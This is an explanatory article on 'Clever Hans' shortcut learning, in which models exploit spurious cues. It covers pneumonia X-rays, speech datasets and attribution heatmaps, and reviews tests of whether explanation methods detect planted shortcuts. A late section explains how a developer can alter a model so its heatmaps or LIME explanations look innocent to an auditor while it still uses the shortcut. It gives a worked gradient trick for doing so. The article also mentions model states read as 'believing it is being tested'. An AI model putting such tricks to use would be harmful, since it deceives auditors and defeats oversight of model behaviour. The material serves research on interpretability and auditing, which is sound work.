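Benjamin Heinzerling's 2019 essay *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* discussed a similar result by Niven and Kao. BERT had reached 77% accuracy on a task of choosing the statement that connects a reason to a claim, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they added altered copies of the examples so that these words no longer favoured either answer, BERT's accuracy fell to about chance.

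### "Clever Hans" and "shortcut learning"

The terms "Clever Hans" and "shortcut" overlap so much that many researchers use them interchangeably. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats Clever Hans behaviour as the use of a shortcut, and describes how researchers have worked on the same problem separately under different names. Of the seven earlier surveys it compares, five use "shortcut" as their main term, one uses "spurious correlation" and one uses "confounder". None uses "Clever Hans", so the name has caught on more as an illustration than as a technical term.

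The terms "Clever Hans" and "shortcut learning" overlap. *All I Hear is Noise*, for example, refers to Clever Hans effects in its title but cites Geirhos and colleagues' paper on shortcut learning for the definition.

"Shortcut" can mean either the cue or a model's reliance on it, and a model can rely on a shortcut without misleading anyone. The uncorrected network on Decoy MNIST, for example, did poorly on the test images, so the problem was already visible in its test score. The name "Clever Hans" fits best when a model does well enough to convince people that it has learned the intended task.

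### Chest X-rays that revealed the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues asked whether networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays would work at other hospitals. They called the unwanted cues "confounding variables". Their study shows what each kind of evidence can contribute, because it combined heatmaps with several other tests.

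They used 158,323 X-rays from three sources:

| Source | X-rays | Patients | X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays than in the NIH ones, partly because most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels were also less strict, counting a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A classifier given X-rays from both sources could therefore predict pneumonia well by identifying the hospital.

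The researchers trained the networks on 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients and held back 20% for testing. They kept all the Indiana X-rays for an external test, which uses data from a hospital that supplied no training data. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Network's training data | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | AUC, Indiana |
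|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. If set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, it would have wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia from the two hospitals and 77% of those from Indiana.

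The rest of the network's row in the table suggests that it did not fail at the new hospital. Its AUC was 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone, so it did at least as well in Indiana as within either training hospital. The unusual result is the 0.931 on the two training hospitals' X-rays combined. On that mixture, the network could raise its AUC by scoring Mount Sinai X-rays higher than NIH ones, regardless of what the lungs looked like. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the same mixture.

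Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing the training data. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the researchers varied only how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
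| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals when the rates were equal. Unequal rates raised its score at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. This is the study's best evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, because the researchers strengthened and weakened that shortcut themselves. But the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

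### What the heatmaps added

A network can exploit which hospital an X-ray came from only if the image reveals it. To test this, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the source of each image. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. They used heatmaps to find out how the network recognized the source.

Their heatmaps were class activation maps, a method introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps, grids that record how strongly each learned feature appears in each part of the image. The network averages each grid and multiplies the averages by the weights for a class:

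score for class c = Σₖ wₖᶜ · (average of fₖ over the grid)

Here fₖ is feature map k and wₖᶜ is its weight for class c. A class activation map applies the same weights before averaging, which gives every cell of the grid its own score:

M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ · fₖ(x, y)

Suppose a network has two feature maps, each with four cells. The first responds to a metal marker and has the values 8, 0, 0 and 0, which average 2. The second responds to lung texture and has the value 1 in every cell, so its average is 1. If their weights for "NIH" are 3 and 1, the NIH score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. In the activation map, the cell with the marker has the value 25 and the others have the value 1. These values average 7, the same as the class score, and 6 of the 7 points come from the marker.

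Zech and colleagues made 7 × 7 maps for 100 NIH X-rays. On average, almost 36 of the 49 cells indicated NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed especially strongly. In individual images, the maps also highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. The researchers concluded that the token made the hospital trivial to identify but that the network did not need the token.

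The maps are weaker evidence that signs of the hospital were all over the image, because each cell of the last layer in such a deep network also receives information from far outside its own part of the picture. A cell over the lungs could therefore indicate NIH partly because of a token in the corner. Covering the token, or giving the network one patch at a time, would have tested this directly.

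The maps also explained the network that identified hospitals, not the ones that detected pneumonia. They revealed a cue that the pneumonia networks could have used, but cannot show whether those networks used it. The evidence that the networks did comes from the external test and the experiment with altered pneumonia rates, neither of which could have identified the metal token.

The researchers found other cues only when they reviewed the images by hand. A network could distinguish X-rays from Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common in the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours and had distinctive text.

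Testing a network on data from other hospitals would not reveal a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube might score well everywhere but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A heatmap that highlighted the tube could expose this problem.

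### Shortcuts found without heatmaps

These episodes could suggest that attribution became the standard way to find shortcuts, and there is some support for this in chemistry. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* (Bajorath, 2024) describes increasing use of attribution methods such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and cites the 2019 paper when discussing Clever Hans effects.

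Bajorath's main example concerns networks that predict how strongly a drug-like molecule binds to a protein. Their accuracy had led researchers to believe that the networks had learned how the two interact. Control calculations and explanation methods later showed that the networks largely remembered similar molecules from the training data. Bajorath also warns that identifying the features behind a prediction does not explain the chemistry, and that explaining it may require further experiments.

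Bajorath describes the use of these methods as "increasing" but gives no figures, so the description doesn't show that they are standard. Researchers in several fields also found important shortcuts without them.

One of the simplest checks is a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of the input and should therefore be unable to do the task. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan, 2019) describes models that answered questions about photographs with relatively high accuracy without seeing the photographs. If the answer to most questions like "Is there a dog in the picture?" is "yes", a model can do well on them by always answering "yes". Researchers also built a test set called VQA-CP, in which the common answers differed from those in the training data. Models did poorly on it, and they gave the common training answers even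 more often than those answers appeared in the training data.

Raimondi, Passemiers and colleagues (2021) used a deliberately simple program to expose a shortcut in cancer research. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* examined programs that distinguish mutations that help a tumour grow from harmless ones. In the usual datasets, the harmful mutations are concentrated in a few genes, while the harmless ones are spread across thousands. A program can therefore do well by recognising the gene and ignoring the mutation.

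The researchers wrote a dummy program that called a mutation harmful whenever its gene contained at least one known harmful mutation. On one dataset, the dummy's AUC was 0.98, higher than any of the 11 real predictors. The dummy had an unfair advantage because it used the labels of the data it was tested on, but its score still shows how well the gene alone can predict those labels.

Raimondi and colleagues then built a new dataset of 4,093 mutations in 153 genes, each with both kinds of mutation. The dummy program's score fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The specialised cancer predictor that had done best on the first dataset fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The researchers called this a Clever Hans effect, although they had used a dummy program and a new test set rather than heatmaps.

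Speech researchers found a similar problem by using partial inputs. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that detected the disease much more accurately in the Pitt corpus, a widely used set of recordings, than in other collections. This made the researchers suspicious, so they trained the network on only the silent parts.

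| Recordings | Accuracy, full recording | Accuracy, silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt corpus, after noise reduction and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin recordings | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS (cleaned Pitt recordings) | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo (cleaned Pitt recordings) | 77.7% | 61.3% |

High accuracy on silence shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model trained on speech uses it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a network on the speech of patients and healthy volunteers, then tested it on the interviewers' speech from the same sessions. It still predicted with 83.1% accuracy whether the interviewee had Alzheimer's. The interviewer's voice should reveal little about the interviewee's health, so the network had probably learned something about the recording conditions, such as background noise. The fall in accuracy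 after cleaning supports this explanation.

As these cases show, attribution became one of several established ways to find shortcuts, not the standard one, and the name "Clever Hans" spread to studies that did not use attribution. The cases are only examples, so they do not establish how common each method is.

### Recent uses

Attribution remains important in newer work by the group that popularised the name. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) applied attribution to models that learn from images without labels. Three of them, Samek, Müller and Montavon, had also worked on the 2019 paper.

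Other systems are often built on unsupervised models, so a shortcut in one can affect many later classifiers. Kauffmann and colleagues adapted explanation methods to such models and found them relying on shortcuts in medical imaging and factory inspection. They also found that the models' performance dropped considerably after plausible changes to the data or how it was processed.

Attribution played a smaller role in *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), whose main test compared full recordings with silent segments in five collections of clinical speech. The scores below are weighted F-scores, which average the F-scores of all classes, weighted by class size.

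| Collection | Task | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Speech disorder (dysarthria) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The TORGO result is the most worrying, although the collection has only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set. The depression result is less striking than its score suggests, because about three quarters of the participants were not depressed and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score roughly 0.66. With these features, classifiers scored lower on silence than on the full recording for both Parkinson's collections.

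The researchers then calculated Shapley values for TORGO, using a different set of 88 acoustic features. The most important features concerned loudness, a plausible shortcut because it can depend on how close the speaker is to the microphone. But after the researchers adjusted all the recordings to the same loudness, the classifier predicted the diagnosis from silence just as well, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.90 before. Other features became important instead.

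## Tests of whether attribution finds an unsuspected shortcut

The best-known cases are all successes, so they cannot establish how reliable attribution methods are. Researchers reported the copyright tag and the aeroplane strips because they had found them, but a shortcut goes unreported if a heatmap misses it and nobody finds it by other means. Ten published discoveries could come from a method that finds ten shortcuts out of twelve, or from one that finds ten out of a thousand. The cases also don't show how often a heatmap highlights something the model does not use.

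Ordinary datasets cannot be used to measure how well attribution finds unsuspected shortcuts. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the shortcuts people want to find in these datasets are unknown by definition. Researchers have therefore built tests where they know at least part of the answer. They either damage the model and see whether the heatmap changes, or plant a shortcut and see whether the heatmap marks it.

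### Randomising the weights or the labels

An edge detector is a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture. Its output can look like a convincing explanation of a model's prediction, even though the filter doesn't use the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this example to warn that if a method's heatmaps stay the same when the model changes, they cannot help anyone find the model's faults.

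In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network only guesses on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained on the true labels. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, for the first test only, and smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing for both tests.

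| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Rate of change of the score for each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map from a late layer | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values discarded on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |
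| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the input | Mixed |

In the mixed cases, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the object remained visible because both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values. If one pixel has the value 0.9 and another 0.1, and both gradients are random, the first product will on average be nine times as large as the second, though either may be positive or negative. A heatmap that ignores signs therefore still shows the bright object.

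The result also concerns LRP's epsilon rule, which is equivalent to gradient × input in networks that have no biases and whose units output zero whenever their total input is negative.

### Replies to the sanity checks

Several researchers dispute what these failures mean. Sundararajan and Taly argue that some of the failures result from ignoring the signs of the attributions, and that Integrated Gradients passes when the signs are kept.

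Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so heatmaps for a trained network and a random one might both show the digit, and both could be right. They designed tasks where the correct heatmap would be unusual. In one, each picture combined an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one. On these tasks it did as well as the plain gradient. The evidence is mostly example heatmaps, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the model.

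LRP's developers replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). Their first argument concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images look. For each patch of heatmaps A and B, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and so is the index, very nearly. The sanity check treats low similarity as success, so a method that produced random noise for every model would get an almost perfect score. Input gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do so well.

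The second argument is that a correct heatmap should often change little when the weights of the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay blank in the heatmap. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. Binder and colleagues prove a result which implies that, with random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger one in the next layer.

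They also ranked the methods by blurring the regions each heatmap scored highest and measuring how fast the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the three gradient-based methods that had done better on the sanity check. The group had an interest in this outcome, but that does not affect their argument about noise, which is mathematical. They accept that a heatmap should depend on the model, and recommend using the sanity check only as a pass-or-fail test.

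The replies weaken the case against guided backpropagation, but they weaken the case for the methods that passed even more, because noise can pass too. A heatmap can also change with every weight in the network and still fail to mark a copyright tag that the classifier relies on. A more direct test is to plant a shortcut and check whether the heatmap marks it.

### Planted backgrounds and image artefacts

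*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used a network that distinguished birds from dogs. The researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut.

The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that marked only the background. They measured similarity with SSIM, on which identical images score 1 and random noise scored almost 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison that took account of each method's own heatmap for the empty background. They concluded that attribution can reveal this kind of shortcut.

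Their results for other faults were less encouraging. When they gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, the heatmaps for those pictures looked much the same as when the labels were right. Heatmaps from one version of LRP hardly changed when the model's upper layers were randomised, and those from guided backpropagation had not changed in a similar test in 2018.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw predictions with heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. Across the three methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the background shortcut. Most participants said that the shortcut model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected other faulty models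 more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong, a clue that is missing when a shortcut produces correct predictions.

Zhou and colleagues questioned the ideal heatmap. They trained a network on the same kind of data and found that it could classify the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, or both together with high accuracy. A heatmap that also marked the dog might therefore have been correct.

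They avoided this problem by assigning labels at random to photographs of easily confused bird species, then altering only the pictures labelled positive. The alteration was a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Nothing else predicted the label, so a network that scored well had to be using the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy on the test pictures.

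For each of these networks, they calculated the share of the heatmap that fell in the altered region F:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The share should be close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. Randomly scattered scores would average 40%, so SHAP was better than chance but still far below 100%. Its success also depended strongly on the kind of alteration. The other four methods were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which the paper's co-author Ribeiro had co-invented.

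Watermarks, like the snow in the husky photographs, were often easier to detect when present than when absent. Making an alteration more visible consistently helped only when SHAP was used to look for watermarks.

Tests on text showed similar problems. Zhou and colleagues labeled beer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The networks scored over 97%. Researchers often read a network's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to its summary of a text, as an explanation. The articles were the only useful words and made up 7.9% of the text, but they received only 10.3% of the attention on average.

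Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2021) planted words in several text datasets and compared four classes of attribution method. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method others had considered too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Developers therefore cannot choose a method by its reputation. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it.

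Finding planted shortcuts in a test doesn't guarantee finding real ones, which may be less clear-cut. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current evaluations might not transfer to practice.

### When the user does not know what to look for

The studies above measured whether heatmaps marked a cue the researchers already knew. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked what a developer who didn't know the cue would see. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background, and it always indicated one particular class.

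An intervention test first confirmed which models relied on the shortcut. The test inserted the cue into pictures that a model had assigned to other classes and measured how many switched to the class the cue indicated. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model. The table shows the average SSIM for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age.

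| Heatmaps compared | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map of the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged X-rays, and the same ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both models on tagged X-rays | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Both models on untagged X-rays | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

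The first row shows that all four methods correctly marked the tag when the model used it. But the scores in the second row are nearly as high, so the methods also marked the tag when the model did not use it. The input gradient, for example, scored 0.65 in the first case and 0.56 in the second. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned little about whether the model depended on it.

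The last row represents a developer whose test pictures happen not to contain the tag. For three of the methods, the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar, but a developer normally has no sound copy of the model to compare with, and a heatmap of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag. The blurred background was harder still to detect, because none of the methods reliably indicated it even when the researchers knew it was there.

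Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise using attribution to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. The user should choose pictures that contain the cue and explain the score for the class it seems to indicate, both of which require already suspecting that cue.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a common scale for scoring different types of explanation. A good score would suggest that an explanation contains the information needed to detect a shortcut, but a person still has to notice it, and the participants in the 2022 study mostly did not.

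### A watermark that predicts nothing

False alarms matter especially for the copyright tag, which became the standard example of what attribution can find. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps highlight a watermark because the model has learned to use it or only because it stands out.

The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks. The AUC of networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, which shows that they had used the shortcut.

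The researchers then explained each network's predictions for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. In every case, the pixels in the watermark's position received about twice the average importance when it was present and about the average when it was absent. For the networks from the first two training sets, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in this importance two factors could explain.

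| Variation explained by | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP, epsilon | LRP, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the test picture has a watermark | 61% | 70% | 68% | 70% | 67% |
| Whether the watermark predicted the class in training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector. When the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without the watermark. The picture itself had not changed, so the scores from these two methods must have depended largely on the pixel values.

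Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly reflect what stands out in the picture, and that earlier success stories need re-examining. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, for two reasons. The researchers ignored the signs of the scores, which changed most in the 2018 sanity checks. They also assumed that a method should give importance only to features that predict the label, but a heatmap is supposed to show what affected one prediction. Heatmaps for networks trained without watermarks gave watermarks the most importance, but watermarks also made those networks less accurate, so they were affecting the predictions. The second training set is the fairer test, because networks trained on it were about equally accurate with and without watermarks. Their heatmaps still highlighted the watermarks.

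The original finding about the horse classifier still holds, because intervention tests confirmed it and the deep network's heatmap did not mark the same tag. The later reports that deep networks use the tag have weaker support, because they rely on heatmaps alone.

### Coughs in happy speech

In a sound recording, attribution can point to moments in time. For *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut in recordings of emotional speech by adding a cough at a random point in every "happy" utterance. The classifier's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

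Their explanation method works much like LIME, but it silences short segments of a recording, in about 3,000 different ways. It then fits a random forest, which can represent combinations of segments that a linear model cannot. To score an explanation, the researchers ranked the segments by importance and calculated how often a segment with the cough ranked above one without it. The average was 0.92, compared with 0.5 for random ranking.

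This is one of the best results for a planted shortcut, but a cough is a favourable case because it is brief, distinct and easy to recognise. The researchers compared six explanation methods on other sounds but tested only one of them on the coughs. They say the explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it, but they didn't test this with listeners. The explanation for a classifier trained without coughs also gave the cough some importance, though much less than it gave the word "great".

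For recordings of drum hits, the researchers ranked the methods both by how well they matched the known position of the sound and by how far the output fell when the segments each method ranked highest were masked. SHAP came last by the first measure and first by the second. In the dispute about sanity checks, Binder and colleagues had defended LRP with a measure of the second kind, so their ranking may not match one based on known answers either.

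### Cues that have no location

Some shortcuts have no particular location in an image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists several that attribution can miss: an object's size, its position, the colour cast, and the absence of a feature. If a classifier uses the size of a cell, the heatmap will mark the cell, as it would for a classifier that uses the right evidence.

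Scoring features other than pixels can in principle help reveal a shortcut. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues split pictures of animals and vehicles into hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to lightness. In one training set, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The AUC of networks trained on this set fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. Only deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright pictures, and it did so only for networks that had learned to use lightness.

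Bender and colleagues instead propose counterfactual images, which are versions of a picture altered as little as possible to change the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier trained to recognise blond hair relies on gender. Starting from a picture of a blond woman, an image generator searches for a similar picture that the classifier labels "not blond", and may produce a blond man. The hair has not changed, so the classifier must have responded to something else. The same procedure could darken the whole picture or enlarge an object, and a heatmap can show neither change.

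The researchers use these images in Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), the repair method that did best overall in Delzer and Bender's comparison. The teacher judging the images doesn't need to name or suspect the shortcut, and only has to recognise blond hair. The method also provides a way to choose between models when the validation data contain the same shortcut:

feedback accuracy = counterfactual images the teacher accepts / all counterfactual images

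The images for this measure come from the validation set, and the teacher accepts an image if the relevant feature has changed. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to score low.

This method comes closer than a heatmap to finding an unsuspected shortcut, but it depends partly on the image generator. It will miss a shortcut if the generator cannot vary the relevant cue, and the cause will be unclear if the generator changes several things at once. The teacher also needs to know the subject, as with Delzer and Bender's tissue samples. Human teachers are impractical when thousands of images need checking. A network trained on shortcut-free data could replace them, but real developers don't have one, or they would use it instead of the faulty classifier.

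### Models altered to produce innocent heatmaps

The tests described so far involve shortcuts that nobody was trying to hide. But several groups have shown that a developer can alter a model so that its explanations look harmless while its predictions stay the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite four such studies in their 2020 paper but focus on accidental faults.

The trick is possible because real inputs leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a horse classifier's score is 2t, where t is the brightness of a pixel in the copyright tag. Suppose also that two neighbouring pixels on the horse, h₁ and h₂, have equal values in every real photograph. The developer changes the score to

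2t + 50(h₁ − h₂)

The added term is zero for every real photograph, so it changes no predictions. But the input gradient is now 50 for h₁, −50 for h₂ and only 2 for the tag, so a heatmap of gradient sizes makes the classifier appear to rely on the horse. In a real network, a developer could get a similar effect by training it further to keep its old predictions while producing the desired heatmaps.

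LIME would not fail on this example, because greying out a patch that contains both pixels leaves them equal. Slack and colleagues exploited a different weakness in LIME. A model can detect LIME's unnatural altered copies and apply a harmless rule to them, while using the shortcut on all other inputs.

Deleting the tag from a photograph would reduce the example classifier's score to zero and so expose it. This kind of intervention test is a useful check on a suspicious developer, provided that the edited picture looks natural, because a crude grey patch could trigger the same switch that makes LIME's explanations misleading.

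Accidental shortcuts are less of a concern here, because ordinary training rewards correct predictions, not misleading heatmaps. A company that knows an auditor will inspect its heatmaps has a reason to make them misleading, as does an attacker who plants a cue in someone else's training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* classes such a planted cue as an intentional shortcut. Honest developers can also end up with misleading heatmaps if they penalise bad heatmaps during training or keep whichever model has the best-looking ones, since both practices favour models whose heatmaps look right.

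### Identifying a state without explaining it

Newer explanation methods produce sentences instead of heatmaps, which might seem to solve the problem of interpretation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that they raise a similar one. Their subject is a method from Anthropic that describes the internal state of a language model in English. One copy of the model turns the state h, a long list of numbers, into a short text. A second copy reads the text and tries to reconstruct the numbers as ĥ. Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h, and the developers measure success by

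1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. The published systems score about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that a text can contain enough information to identify a state without correctly describing what the state does, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. For example, a text might include the claim that the model believes it is being tested. The developers found that the frequency of such descriptions changed as expected when they varied how realistic the prompts were. But the underlying state could just as well represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format, which would vary in the same way.

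They prefer explanations that researchers can test by intervening. In one experiment, a model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers replaced an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If their explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed that way.

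Similarly, a heatmap can highlight the corner of a photograph without showing whether the classifier depends on the tag there. The watermark experiments suggest that heatmaps often highlight the corner whether or not the classifier depends on the tag.

An explanation can be a useful lead before anyone has shown that it is accurate. The English descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt pointed to this. The developers therefore searched the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated responses.
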